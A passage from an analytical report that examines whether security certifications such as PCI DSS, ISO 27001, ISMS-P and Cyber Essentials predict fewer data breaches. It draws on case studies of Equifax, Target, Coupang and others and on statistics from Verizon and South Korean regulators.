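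Target said in government filings that it expected investigators to find it noncompliant, despite the September certificate, because they nearly always reach that finding after a breach. A Trustwave senior vice president testified at a U.S. House hearing, as did the general manager of the council that publishes PCI DSS. Digital Transactions, another trade publication, counted Target among a growing number of retailers and processors that reported a breach less than a year after they said they had passed their annual inspection.

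### Equifax

Equifax, one of the main American credit bureaus, sells information about consumers to lenders and employers. In 2017 attackers stole names, Social Security numbers, birth dates and other details of about 148 million people in the United States. Equifax's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to investors for that year, also lists the theft of credit card numbers of about 209,000 American and Canadian consumers and documents from disputes involving about 182,000 consumers.

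Equifax's annual report is the best public evidence that the company held certificates at the time of the breach. It says that some customers and data suppliers require ISO certifications "such as ISO 27001", and that the breach led to the suspension of "certain of our ISO certifications" and some payment card certifications. The report does not give the dates or scope of the suspended certificates, or say which ISO standards were involved.

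The attackers entered through a known flaw in Apache Struts, software that ran the website where consumers disputed errors in their credit files. On 9 March 2017, Equifax's technical staff were told to patch the flaw within 48 hours but did not. According to the House Oversight Committee (2018), the attack began on 13 May and lasted 76 days. The attackers found a file of unencrypted usernames and passwords that gave them access to 48 databases unrelated to the dispute system. They ran about 9,000 queries and found unencrypted personal data 265 times. Equifax did not notice the data leaving because the device meant to monitor the traffic had been inactive for 19 months. Its digital certificate, which is unrelated to security certification, had expired.

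*Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (House Oversight Committee, 2018), which summarizes a Republican staff report, calls the breach "entirely preventable". The investigation took 14 months and covered more than 122,000 pages of documents.

The unpatched flaw became known in March 2017. If the last audit was earlier, the failure to patch looks like a lapse after the assessment. However, investors who sued the company allege that consultants and others had repeatedly warned it about poor patching, and that senior management ignored a 2016 audit by the consultancy Deloitte (*In re Equifax Inc. Securities Litigation*, 2018). If these allegations are true, the patching process was already weak when the ISO auditor examined it, and the auditor missed the weakness.

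The monitoring device's 19-month outage is stronger evidence against the audit, because surveillance audits are usually less than 19 months apart. If the ISO certificate covered the dispute system, an auditor should have visited at least once during the outage. Either the auditor missed the outage or the system was out of scope. Excluding the system from scope would have given customers little comfort, since the attackers moved from it to 48 others. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that Equifax Canada's security infrastructure was highly integrated with that of its American parent. A certificate covering only one of the two companies would have left out systems that company's security depended on.

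The choice of assessor also drew criticism. BIIA's *Equifax reported that its customer-required ISO certification from EY CertifyPoint was suspended* summarizes a MarketWatch investigation into the certifier, a subsidiary of Ernst & Young, which also audited Equifax's accounts. EY CertifyPoint had audited and certified the company's processes for updating software, fixing bugs and detecting intrusions. Those processes failed, so if the summary is accurate, the certificate cannot be defended on the grounds that its scope was too narrow. The summary also describes a possible conflict of interest, since Ernst & Young earned other income from the client its subsidiary was assessing, but it does not prove that this affected the certification audit.

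Equifax later announced that it had regained all its certifications. A brochure for its employment-verification service (Equifax, 2021) advertises "ISO 27001-global certification" along with SOC 2 reports and a PCI certificate. The word "global" does not specify which systems the auditor examined.

### PowerSchool

PowerSchool sells software that schools use to keep records on students and staff. Between 19 and 28 December 2024, an attacker used a contractor's stolen credentials to enter PowerSource, PowerSchool's customer support portal, and from there reached its clients' student records. The stolen data included contact details and birth dates and, for some people, medical alerts and Canadian social insurance numbers. The breach affected more than 5.2 million people in Canada, about 3.86 million of them in Ontario, according to *IPC Rules*, a bulletin from the law firm Lerners.

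The evidence of certification is weaker here than in the other cases. In its *Letter of Commitment to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2025), PowerSchool promised to show by 31 March 2026 that it had "obtained recertification" under ISO 27001. This implies an earlier certificate, but the letter gives neither its date nor its scope, so it does not prove that the certificate was valid in December 2024. The letter does not mention SOC 2. PowerSchool is therefore a probable example for ISO 27001 and an undocumented one for SOC 2. RBS WorldPay is the better fourth case for readers who want firm evidence of a certificate.

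After the breach, PowerSchool restricted access to the portal, tightened password rules, and made users connect through the company's private network, which requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password). If the portal had required multi-factor authentication earlier, the stolen credentials would probably not have been enough to get in. The account also had elevated administrative privileges, and many schools had left on a remote maintenance feature that gave support staff unrestricted access to their records.

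PowerSchool's monitoring also failed. Someone had used the same credentials to enter the portal in August 2024, and PowerSchool discovered the December theft only when it received a ransom demand.

ISO 27001 lets firms choose their own controls, so an auditor could have approved PowerSchool's system without multi-factor authentication on the support portal. But if PowerSchool's own documents required stronger authentication, the auditor missed a fault. If the certificate excluded the portal, the audit did not cover it. PowerSchool's Statement of Applicability, its list of controls, would probably show which explanation is correct.

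Provincial regulators examined the schools' role in the breach. In *Ontario and Alberta privacy commissioners release investigation findings into PowerSchool breach* (2025), the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta stresses that school boards must maintain high standards of protection when they use service providers. The federal commissioner agreed to discontinue the complaints against PowerSchool in return for commitments the company made without admitting wrongdoing. Besides recertification, these include an independent assessment of how effective its safeguards are and how well it can prevent, detect and respond to breaches. The commissioner evidently wanted more assurance than an ISO certificate gives.

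| Firm | Certificate and date | Data exposed | Most likely type of failure | What happened to the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartland | PCI DSS, April 2008 | Potentially over 100 million cards | Missed fault, or system out of scope | Off Visa's list by March 2009, back in May |
| RBS WorldPay | PCI DSS, June 2008 | Up to 1.5 million cardholders | Not established | Same as Heartland |
| Target | PCI DSS, 20 September 2013 | 40 million cards; details of up to 70 million customers | Control not required, or missed fault; also a lapse in responding to warnings | Target expected a finding of noncompliance |
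| Equifax | ISO 27001 and PCI DSS, dates undisclosed | About 148 million people in the US | Missed fault or lapse; possibly out of scope | Some suspended, later regained |
| PowerSchool | ISO 27001, implied but undated | Over 5.2 million people in Canada alone | Control not required (tentative) | Recertification promised by March 2026 |

### What the cases can prove

Target and Heartland had been certified only weeks or months before the thefts from their payment systems, so even recent certification does not guarantee that a firm will avoid a breach.

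But the cases cannot show whether certified firms are at lower risk than others, because they leave out certified firms that were not breached and all uncertified firms. Suppose 24,000 organizations hold a certificate that halves their yearly risk of a breach from 6 per cent to 3, as in the invented example. They would still suffer 720 breaches a year, compared with 1,440 if the certificate had no effect. A journalist looking for embarrassing failures at certified firms would find plenty either way.

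Visa and MasterCard kept the lists of merchants and their assessors secret. After the Target breach, outsiders therefore could not count how many of Trustwave's other clients had suffered a breach soon after passing an assessment, or how many had not.

Famous cases are an unrepresentative sample. A breach makes headlines if it affects millions of people, and the organizations that hold data on millions are large and therefore more likely to be certified. A list of the biggest breaches will tend to include certified firms even if certification reduces risk. South Korean examples include SK Telecom and Coupang.

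The details of a single breach can help people who write the standard or supervise assessors understand how a certificate can fail, but they don't show how often it fails or whether uncertified firms have the same faults more often. Equifax left a critical flaw unpatched for months, but uncertified companies of its size may patch even more slowly. If they do, the certificate predicted lower risk despite the breach.

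### The claim that no certified firm was among the largest breaches

The same test applies to evidence in favor of certification. PECB, which sells ISO 27001 training, audits and certification, surveyed the largest data breaches of 2014 and 2015. It reported that none of the breached companies were certified under ISO 27001 at the time, and concluded that more companies should get certified to reduce or eliminate breaches.

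PECB's finding fills one cell of the comparison, the number of breached firms with a certificate, and puts zero in it. How impressive that is depends on how many certified firms one would expect on such a list by chance. Suppose the list has 20 companies and certification has no connection with breaches:

| Share of comparable companies that are certified | Chance that none of the 20 is certified |
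|---|---|
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 20% | 1% |

The finding would be strong evidence if a fifth of comparable companies held the certificate, but almost no evidence if only one in a hundred did. Comparable companies are those that hold enough data to appear on the list, in the countries where the breaches happened. PECB doesn't give the certified share of that group. It gives only the world total, 22,349 certified companies in 2013 and 1,623 more in 2014, which is a very small share of all companies.

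Even if certified firms were reliably absent from major breaches, this could be a selection effect. PECB also says that growth in certificates reduced security incidents in Britain, but it gives no incident counts.

PECB treats uncertified firms much as Visa treated Heartland. It writes that the breached companies either had not implemented ISO 27001 or had not implemented it properly. But it also acknowledges that some had implemented the standard without outside certification, which makes it impossible to determine how well they complied. PECB therefore cannot know that these companies implemented it badly, and seems to have inferred this from the breach itself. They are the most interesting companies on the list because they may have had the same controls as certified firms and still been breached.

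## South Korea's count of breaches among certified companies

South Korea's privacy regulator has counted how many certified companies had a breach, which is more useful than PECB's count of how many breached companies were certified.

ISMS-P is a government-run scheme that certifies how companies manage information security and personal data. It took its present form on 7 November 2018, when the government merged two older certificates, according to the *ISMS-P* page of the regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC). The law firm Shin & Kim describes it as modelled on ISO 27001 and its companion standard, ISO 27002. According to *Cybersecurity 2026* by Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) and accredited bodies carry out the audits, and a certificate lasts three years with a review every year. Like an ISO 27001 certificate, it may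 cover the whole company or only a few of its services.

A related certificate, ISMS, leaves out the personal data part of ISMS-P. ISMS is compulsory for many firms, including those with at least 10 billion won (about $7.5 million) in yearly revenue from online services or a million daily users, according to *ISMS-P / ISO 27001 인증 컨설팅*, a leaflet from AhnLab, a security company that sells help with certification. ISMS-P has been voluntary.

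### Twenty-seven companies out of 263

In December 2025, 263 companies held ISMS-P certificates and 27 of them, about 10 per cent, had suffered data breaches. KISA had never revoked a certificate. Asia Business Daily's *Get-Out-of-Fines?* reported these figures along with criticism that the scheme had become a formality.

That article doesn't give the period in which the breaches happened, and 10 per cent could be terrible or fairly good depending on its length. A later Asia Business Daily article, *"내 정보는 동네북인가"…보안인증 '이틀'만에 털리기도*, reports that the regulator had counted 33 breaches at the 27 companies over five years. If all 263 companies had been certified throughout, that would be about 2.5 breaches a year per 100 companies. But the scheme grew quickly, so many must have joined partway through. If the average company had been certified for half the period, and every breach came after certification,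 the rate would be about 5.

Some of the breaches may have happened before the company was certified. The regulator seems to have taken the companies that held certificates in December 2025 and counted their breaches over the previous five years, so the count would include companies that got certified because of a breach and leave out those that lost their certificates after one.

The number of certified companies also doesn't quite fit the number of certificates. Asia Business Daily reports 278 certificates issued in 2023, 230 in 2024 and 248 in 2025, a total of nearly three times the number of certified companies. Renewals can't explain this, since a certificate lasts three years. Either many companies hold several certificates for separate services, or the yearly figures are for all certificates in force, not just those issued that year.

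The biggest gap is that nobody has published the five-year breach rate for similar companies without the certificate. If 20 per cent of them had a breach, the relative risk for certified companies would be about 0.5, and ISMS-P would predict fewer breaches. If only 5 per cent did, the relative risk would be about 2, and ISMS-P would predict more.

Critics and defenders of the scheme have mostly argued without this number. 강 (2026), in *[보안칼럼] 침해사고와 보안 인증*, a column by a professor of information security, calls the criticism excessive. He argues that the criteria for a management-system certificate cover incident response because incidents are expected, and that no certificate can guarantee safety against attackers who keep finding new methods. He also notes that some of the breached companies held ISO 27001 certificates, yet hardly anyone blamed ISO. These are sound replies to people who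 treat a single breach as proof of failure, but they don't help a customer judge whether certified companies have fewer breaches than others.

### What a fair comparison would need

Certified companies in South Korea include bigger targets, such as telecom operators and the largest online shops, so comparing them with all uncertified companies would be unfair. Researchers could adjust for some of this difference with existing records. Kim and Kim (2023), in *정보보호 공시 데이터를 이용한 정보보호 관리체계 인증과 조직의 특성 분석*, combined KISA's data with companies' security disclosures and financial filings to study which kinds of organization hold certificates. Adding the regulator's breach records would let researchers compare certified and uncertified companies of similar size and security spending.

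For larger firms, however, there may be few uncertified companies to compare, because the law already requires them to hold ISMS. Comparing ISMS-P holders with companies that hold only ISMS would mainly test the personal data part of the scheme. A better test of certification itself might compare firms just above and just below the legal threshold. A company with 10.1 billion won in online revenue must get ISMS, while an otherwise similar one with 9.9 billion need not. If the firms just above the threshold had fewer breaches, certification would be the likely cause. This test would need many firms near the threshold and reliable records of breaches at small companies.

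Uneven reporting probably also distorts the count by making smaller, uncertified firms look safer than they are. Companies must report an intrusion within 24 hours of discovering it, whether or not they hold a certificate, but a breach at a large company is harder to hide. The regulator began investigating KT, a telecom operator, after reports of fraudulent mobile payments, and its rival LG Uplus after a hacking magazine wrote about stolen data.

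The count for certified companies is also too low, by an unknown amount. KT found malware on its servers in March 2024 and did not report it, according to PIPC (2026). It later deleted logs, and the regulator could not establish what had happened on 38 infected servers. Under the regulator's guidelines, a leak occurs when personal data leaves the company's control and an outsider could learn it. The 33 therefore presumably exclude thefts of business secrets and intrusions with no evidence of such a leak.

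### The claim that breaches "exceeded 75%"

The English text of Asia Business Daily's *ISMS Reduced to "Formal Certification"... Hacking Surges After Yoon Administration's Simplification Policy* reports that "the rate of security breaches at ISMS-certified companies exceeded 75%" in the first half of 2025. Taken literally, this means more than three in four certified companies had a breach within six months.

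The article's subheading gives a different meaning, with breaches "up 50%" at private companies and "up 75%" at ISMS-certified ones. The 75% figure therefore describes growth in the number of incidents, not the share of companies affected. A rise from five incidents to nine would be large enough. The article doesn't give the underlying counts or make clear whether it compares six months with another six months or with a full year.

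The figures come from a Democratic Party lawmaker, apparently using data from the Ministry of Science and ICT. He blamed the increase on the previous government, which had introduced a simplified certificate with fewer on-site inspections. Incidents could also have risen because more companies were certified or because they detected more attacks. The figure concerns ISMS and covers a different group of companies from the 263, so it is not evidence that the true rate among ISMS-P holders is above 10 per cent.

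### Three breaches and what the certificates covered

SK Telecom, a mobile operator, lost personal data and SIM card information belonging to about 23.24 million people. Its ISMS-P certificate covered only customer services such as T World and T Membership, Asia Business Daily reports.

KT's certificate had a similar gap. Attackers copied the login credentials of lost femtocells, small base stations that improve indoor reception, into their own devices. The devices had access to KT's internal network for nearly a year, until September 2025. The attackers intercepted payment codes sent to customers' phones and stole about 240 million won from 368 people. The breach exposed the data of 16,647 subscribers. KT had made the credentials valid for ten years and accepted connections from foreign internet addresses. PIPC found that the certificate covered some of KT's IT services and recommended extending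 it to the telecom network. The servers with malware, by contrast, belonged to KT's IT service network, so some may have been within the certificate's scope.

The certificate held by Coupang, the country's largest online retailer, covered all its services, so a narrow scope does not explain its breach. A former developer had taken a signing key for the login system and used it to forge the electronic passes that customers receive when they log in. Between April and November 2025, the attacker used these passes to collect the data of more than 37.5 million people. Coupang's servers did not check whether a pass had been properly issued, and the company had no adequate procedure for replacing a key when an employee who knew it left, according to ZDNet Korea's *쿠팡, 개인정보 3367만건 유출…배송지 목록 1.4억 회 조회*. Coupang had previously had testers attack the system of passes, but it fixed only the individual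 faults they found. It learned of the theft after a customer complained about a suspicious email.

Government investigators found in February 2026 that Coupang fell short of the ISMS-P criteria on separating duties and managing encryption keys (박, 2026, *3755만명 개인정보 털린 쿠팡, 보안인증 박탈되나…9일 청문*). The standard therefore required the missing controls. KISA had renewed Coupang's certificate in March 2024, and a yearly review should have been due at about the time the attacker was preparing the theft. Unless Coupang's key management got worse soon after the renewal, the auditors probably missed the problem.

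Lotte Card, a credit card company, had even less time for its controls to lapse. Attackers broke into its online payment system two days after the company received its ISMS-P certificate, and took the data of 2.97 million people.

The 27 companies probably include SK Telecom and KT. Attackers breached both through systems that ISMS-P auditors didn't have to examine, so including them makes the count a poor test of the certified controls.

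### Whether certification reduced fines

The regulator can reduce a company's fine if the company has made efforts to protect personal data, and an ISMS-P certificate can count as such an effort. Asia Business Daily reports that the reduction can be up to 50 per cent of the amount reached at one stage of the calculation, or up to 40 per cent for lesser penalties.

SK Telecom was fined 134.8 billion won (about $100 million). Its certification did not qualify it for a reduced fine because the certificate's scope was too narrow. KT was fined 54 billion won, and the regulator did not mention any reduction for certification in its statement on KT.

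Coupang had the best claim to a discount, since its certificate covered the services that leaked the data. It was fined 423.6 billion won (about $316 million) for the breach and another 201.1 billion for collecting records of users' activity on other websites without their consent. The legal maximum was 3 per cent of relevant revenue, which Dong-Ilbo's *고객 정보 털린 쿠팡, 온라인 기록 무단수집해 광고에 쓰기도* (2026) puts at about 30 trillion won for the breach, so the breach fine was a little under half of the 900 billion maximum. This doesn't prove that Coupang got a discount, because the regulator doesn't start from the maximum. *개인정보위 과징금 절반이 쿠팡 몫…6247억 적정했나* (구, 2026) reports industry calls for a clearer explanation of how aggravating and mitigating factors affect such fines. Coupang has sued to overturn its fine, and a Seoul court refused to suspend it in the meantime, according to Jeong's *Court keeps Coupang's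 record data breach fine in force*.

So the rules allow a discount, but none of these three cases is a confirmed example. The possibility of a discount can still affect which companies seek certification. Suppose certification would save a company 10 billion won in fines after a breach. That saving is worth an average of 700 million won a year to a careless company with a 7 per cent yearly risk of a breach, and 200 million to a careful one with a 2 per cent risk. The discount therefore gives the careless company more reason to get certified, but certification needs to appeal more to careful companies to be a useful signal of security. The discount may have become more valuable in September 2026, when the maximum fine rose to 10 per cent of total revenue for the most serious cases.

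### The reforms

The government announced an overhaul on 6 December 2025, a few weeks after Coupang's breach became known. On 29 December it set out when a certificate should be revoked, and in March 2026 the legislature changed two laws so that ISMS-P could become compulsory and standards could vary with risk. A detailed plan followed on 10 April.

| Change | Planned start |
|---|---|
| Revocation as a rule if a violation harms more than 10 million people, is repeated, or is deliberate or grossly negligent with serious social effects | Announced in December 2025 for immediate use; stricter revocation rules also part of the April plan for the second half of 2026 |
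| Continuing checks after certification, and a special audit after a major incident | Second half of 2026 |
| Compulsory ISMS-P for mobile operators, major public systems, identity verification services and other large holders of personal data | 2027 |
| Three tiers (enhanced, standard and simplified), with the strictest tests for companies such as telecom operators | 2027 |

The plan gradually extends certification to all equipment behind a certified service, including anything connected to the internet that an attacker could use to get in. This change responds most directly to the SK Telecom and KT breaches. Asia Business Daily's *Comprehensive Overhaul of Information Security Certification Program* reports that auditors will also check basics such as patching and password encryption before the main audit, and will rely more on live demonstrations and penetration tests. Coupang's experience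 suggests that penetration tests will help only if auditors also check that the company has fixed the cause of each fault.

As of October 2025, the government had not sanctioned KISA or any audit body over the breaches at certified companies. Under the plan, a survey after each audit will rate the audit body's reliability, and the results will affect how much work it gets the following year. This is a weaker check than the one in Gujarat, where auditors' pay depended on a second set of measurements, and it could reward leniency if the audited companies answer the survey.

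The draft criteria for the enhanced tier include online service companies with revenue of at least 3 trillion won. 강 questions whether the government should be devising new standards for such companies at all. He would rather hold them responsible for their failures than spend tax money on this work.

The first visible result is the case against Coupang. KISA has begun proceedings to revoke the company's certificate and scheduled a hearing for 9 December 2026, after which a certification committee will decide. A revocation would be the first since the scheme began in 2018. The committee must decide whether the December 2025 criteria apply to a breach that happened before they were introduced. Without the certificate, Coupang could no longer advertise it or use it to seek a lower fine for later violations.

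The compulsory certificates and the new tiers start in 2027, so breach figures for 2026 can't show whether they work. Revocations could also distort later figures, much as Visa's removals did. If Coupang loses its certificate and the regulator repeats its count for the companies still certified, the count would fall from 27 breached companies out of 263 to 26 out of 262, and from 33 breaches to 29, without anyone being safer.

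## Forensic investigations of payment-card breaches

South Korea's regulator counted breaches at certified companies but published no figure for uncertified ones. The payment-card figures cover two groups of firms because Verizon, an American telecoms company with a security consulting business, both assesses firms against PCI DSS and investigates card thefts. Since 2010 it has compared the firms it assessed with those whose breaches it investigated.

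### The two groups

For its 2010 report, Verizon compared about 200 assessments from 2008 and 2009 with its breach cases. According to a Verizon press release, its investigators end each case by judging how far the victim complied with PCI DSS. Only 22 per cent of the assessed firms were fully compliant when the assessor first examined them, although the average firm passed 81 per cent of the tests. Breached firms were 50 per cent less likely to be compliant.

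Breached firms also met individual requirements less often than assessed firms did. According to Network Computing's *Verizon PCI Report* (2010), 43 per cent of assessed firms met the requirement to protect stored card data, compared with 19 per cent of breached firms. The figures were 39 and 15 per cent for monitoring access, and 38 and 19 per cent for regular security testing.

These are shares of breached firms that complied, whereas a customer wants the share of compliant firms that suffer a breach. The relative risk can still be worked out, even without knowing the base rate. If 22 per cent of firms in general were fully compliant and 11 per cent of breached firms were, then

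relative risk = (0.11 / 0.22) ÷ (0.89 / 0.78) ≈ 0.44

Compliant firms would then have suffered breaches a little less than half as often as other firms. This assumes that Verizon's clients resembled the firms at risk and that both groups faced an equally strict test.

Verizon concluded in a press release that compliance can help prevent breaches, but its reports were apparently more cautious. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Verizon Once Again Reports Widespread Shortfalls in Payment Card Industry Data Security* (2011), the 2011 report again found that breached firms were less likely to be compliant, but neither it nor the previous report drew broader conclusions.

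Later editions made a stronger claim. Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report* said that none of the victims in the nearly 300 card breaches the company investigated between 2010 and 2016 was fully compliant when breached. Its 2015 report had said the same of every breach the company had studied in ten years, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Businesses must be vigilant in maintaining*. That period seems to include the cases behind the 2010 report. If none of those victims was fully compliant, the "50 per cent less likely" figure must refer to individual requirements, and the relative risk of 0.44 doesn't apply to full compliance.

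Verizon measures full compliance among the assessed firms at an interim assessment, before each year's final one. The table combines data from the 2017 edition and the latest, the *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024).

| Year | Firms fully compliant at interim assessment | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 11.1% | 14.4% |
| 2013 | 20.0% | 6.4% |
| 2014 | 37.1% | 7.4% |
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
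| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

The dates of the first three rows are uncertain because Verizon (2016) dates the same compliance figures one year later. The argument below doesn't depend on which dates are right.

### Whether zero in 300 could be luck

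In one set of Verizon's results, 92.5 per cent of assessed firms failed the interim assessment, Digital Transactions reports, which is worse than any year in the table. Suppose breached firms were fully compliant as rarely as that, in 7.5 per cent of cases. The chance of finding no compliant firm among 300 would be

0.925³⁰⁰ ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹¹

or about one in 14 billion. Some breaches may be connected, for example if one gang robs many shops through the same software supplier. But even with only 100 independent cases, the chance would be about 4 in 10,000.

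So chance can't explain the difference. If the 300 cases are independent, finding no fully compliant firms among them implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that investigators would find fewer than 1 per cent of breached firms fully compliant. Taken at face value, this means full compliance cuts the risk of a breach by more than 85 per cent.

### How hard investigators look

The two groups were examined differently, however. An assessment typically lasts a week or two, and the assessor checks only some of the firm's sites and machines. According to Verizon's 2015 report, as quoted in Digital Transactions, passing shows that the firm could demonstrate compliance "at that moment" for the sample checked. An investigator already knows that a theft occurred and can follow the thieves' route through the network.

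If two of a chain's 100 cash registers lack a required patch, an assessor who examines ten at random will miss both 81 per cent of the time. If thieves got in through one of them, the forensic investigator will almost certainly find the fault.

The length of the standard makes this difference very large. The version of PCI DSS in force until 2024 had 252 control requirements. Suppose a firm has 250 controls and each is in place on a given day with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are in place is

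0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

Only about 8 per cent of firms would pass a complete search, whether or not they had suffered a breach. If investigators search completely and assessors don't, breached firms will look much less compliant than other firms, even if compliance gives no protection.

This doesn't quite account for Verizon's result. If 8 per cent of firms could pass a complete search, about 24 of the 300 victims should have passed, and none did. For harder searching to explain the zero on its own, controls have to be somewhat less reliable:

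| Chance that each control is in place | Firms that would pass a complete search | Chance that none of 300 would pass |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 78% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 8% | About 1 in 100 billion |
| 98% | 0.6% | 15% |
| 97% | 0.05% | 86% |
| 95% | 0.0003% | 99.9% |

The average firm in Verizon's 2016 sample had 94.2 per cent of its controls in place, which is worse than any row of the table. On this model, zero in 300 would be almost inevitable. But the model must be too pessimistic, because it also predicts that practically no firm would have been fully compliant in 2016, when 55.4 per cent passed. Either assessors overlooked a great deal or, more likely, failures are concentrated in badly run firms, in which case some firms may pass even a complete search. The calculation shows that hindsight could account for most or all of Verizon's result, but it can't show the actual share.

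Investigators also know where to look after a breach. Dissent (2010), in *Verizon PCI DSS Compliance Study*, reports that the ten most common ways of stealing card data were all within the scope of PCI DSS, and that most came under several layers of controls. A successful theft therefore usually means that some required control was missing or not working, so the finding that no victim was fully compliant adds little to the fact that the theft succeeded.

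Verizon's comparison has no group of unbreached firms searched just as thoroughly, ideally by investigators who don't know which firms were robbed.

### Other problems with the comparison

The comparison may suffer from a selection effect, because the assessed firms and the breached firms are separate groups that may differ in more than compliance. Weiss reports that the assessments behind the 2015 report covered mostly Fortune 500 companies. If many of the breached firms were small merchants that had never hired an assessor, Verizon was partly comparing large firms with small ones. Large firms may have both better compliance and fewer successful thefts for reasons such as bigger security teams.

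The compliance rate also depends heavily on which firms are assessed. It rose from 27.9 per cent in 2019 to 43.4 per cent in 2020, and Verizon's *The state of compliance* (2022) attributes this mainly to a larger share of firms from Asia and the Pacific, where compliance was much higher. Verizon's *Methodology* says the sample is not necessarily representative and that the company does not know what share of the world's assessments it covers. The 2023 rate of 14.3 per cent probably comes from only about 65 assessment reports, judging by the number of requirements checked, which would mean about nine firms were fully compliant. Verizon thinks the work of moving to a new version of the standard contributed to the fall.

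Verizon also has a commercial interest. It has completed 20,000 compliance assessments since 2012, according to *Beyond PCI*, a presentation by Breat, one of its consultants. The finding that every victim was noncompliant makes assessments look worth buying, and it makes the victims look responsible for the breaches rather than the standard or the assessors. The people who judged whether the victims were compliant worked for Verizon, and outsiders can't check their judgments because the case files are confidential. This isn't evidence that Verizon misreported its cases.

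A firm can also fall short of "fully compliant" by missing one control or a hundred, and the label does not show which ones. The share of fully compliant firms fell by about three quarters between 2016 and 2023, yet the average firm was missing 4.5 per cent of controls in 2023, down from 5.8 per cent in 2016. In 2023, 27.7 per cent of firms lacked a proper inventory of the equipment covered by the standard, which is a weakness but presumably a less urgent one than leaving card numbers unencrypted.

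Results for single requirements are better evidence, because each requirement contains far fewer than 250 controls and a thorough search is less certain to find a failure. Verizon reports that 80.1 per cent of breached firms failed the requirement to protect stored card data, while 77.0 per cent of assessed firms met it in 2016. The two figures cover different periods, since the breaches go back to 2010, when only 43 per cent of assessed firms met the requirement. That is still more than twice the roughly 20 per cent of breached firms that met it.

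Hindsight can still affect this comparison, since an investigator of stolen card data will look closely at how the firm stored it. Researchers could check for this by comparing the two groups on requirements unrelated to the theft, such as physical locks in a case of remote hacking. If breached firms did as badly on those as on the related requirements, the likely explanation would be general carelessness or a more thorough search by investigators, not the protective effect of the particular control.

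### Compliance that lapses after the assessment

Defenders of PCI DSS reply that firms comply at the time of the assessment and then let their controls lapse. Jennifer Mack, Verizon's director of PCI consulting, told Network Computing in 2010 that the measures "will work if implemented and maintained". Troy Leach, then chief technology officer of the council that publishes the standard, made the same point in Goodspeed's interview *Council CTO on Verizon’s 2018 Payment Security Report* (2018).

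There is good evidence that firms fall out of compliance quickly. Verizon (2015) found that only 29 per cent of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after they had passed. Two years later, Verizon reported that nearly half lapse within a year. Almost all the firms in its 2024 report had passed an earlier assessment, but only one in seven was fully compliant at the interim check.

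A firm can fall out of compliance without anyone switching off a control. Verizon gives the example of a firm that keeps its card data on a separate part of its network, then opens a branch, installs a Wi-Fi router or changes a business partner without checking that the separation still holds. The assessor was right to pass the firm, but the certificate describes the network as it was before the change.

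The pattern of failures supports this account. In 2023, 90.5 per cent of firms met the requirement to encrypt card data sent over public networks, which mostly involves setting systems up properly. Only 47.6 per cent met the requirement for regular testing, which takes work throughout the year. The most common failure, at 38.5 per cent of firms, concerned the vulnerability scans that firms must repeat every quarter.

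Some apparent lapses in compliance, though, are probably faults that an earlier assessor missed. In American Banker's *More Merchants Reach PCI Compliance, But Not All Stay There* (2015), an executive at the security company Thales said that companies fall out of compliance "almost instantly". A firm that fails so soon after passing may never have complied, and an interim assessment can't distinguish a missed fault from a genuine lapse.

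Even if the defenders are right, a certificate predicts much less than continuous compliance would, because customers and insurers can see only that a firm passed at some point in the past year, not whether it complies today. Suppose that firms have a 6 per cent yearly risk of a breach while they are out of compliance and 1.2 per cent while they comply. A firm that complied all year would have a relative risk of 0.2 compared with one that never complied. If the typical certified firm complies for six months and then lapses, its risk averages 3.6 per cent and its relative risk is 0.6, even though the standard works very well while firms follow it.

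The example assumes that a lapse restores the full risk, which understates the certificate's benefit if most lapses are trivial. But defenders of certification can't rely on both this objection and the finding that none of the 300 victims was fully compliant. If trivial lapses hardly matter, a victim's failure to be fully compliant is weak evidence of why the breach happened. To count only serious lapses, Verizon would have to review its cases and report how many victims had one.

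Verizon itself calls failures of individual controls "largely inevitable" and asks only that they be brief. If hardly any firm keeps every control in place all year, the claim that full and continuous compliance prevents breaches is nearly impossible to test and not very useful to a customer choosing among real firms.

To judge the certificate, a customer would need to know how many of the nearly 300 victims held a valid one when they were breached, and how many comparable firms did. Verizon's headline finding includes neither number. Heartland and Target had both passed shortly before their thefts, so if other victims were like them, some probably held valid certificates. Interim results would be more useful to customers than the yearly certificate, but Verizon publishes them only as anonymous averages.

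## Insurance claims under the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme

An insurer knows how many firms it covers and how many of them make a claim, so it can calculate one rate for certified firms and another for uncertified ones. Neither South Korea's regulator nor Verizon has published such rates. The best-known figure of this kind comes from the UK government, which reports that organizations certified under Cyber Essentials make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims.

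### Five controls and two grades

The scheme grew out of government investigations into attacks on several large organizations. The investigators judged that one or more of five ordinary controls would have stopped each attack, according to Anne W, in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, who heads industry assurance at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The scheme launched in 2014 and still has the same five controls:

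- Firewalls, so that outsiders can reach only the services that need to be on the internet.
- Secure configuration, which means setting up devices with only the functions they need.
- User access control, so that each account can open only what its user requires.
- Malware protection, to stop known malicious software from running.
- Security update management, so that devices and software receive fixes for known flaws.

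The basic certificate requires a firm to complete an online assessment, have it signed off at board level and send supporting documents to a certification body for review. The higher grade, Cyber Essentials Plus, also requires an assessor to test a sample of the firm's equipment. Certificates last a year. Pye Tait Consulting's government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) reports that 31,294 organizations were certified in the year to February 2024, of which 9,905 also had Plus. This means that about two thirds of certified organizations had no equipment tested by an outsider for the certificate.

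### From 60 to 92 per cent

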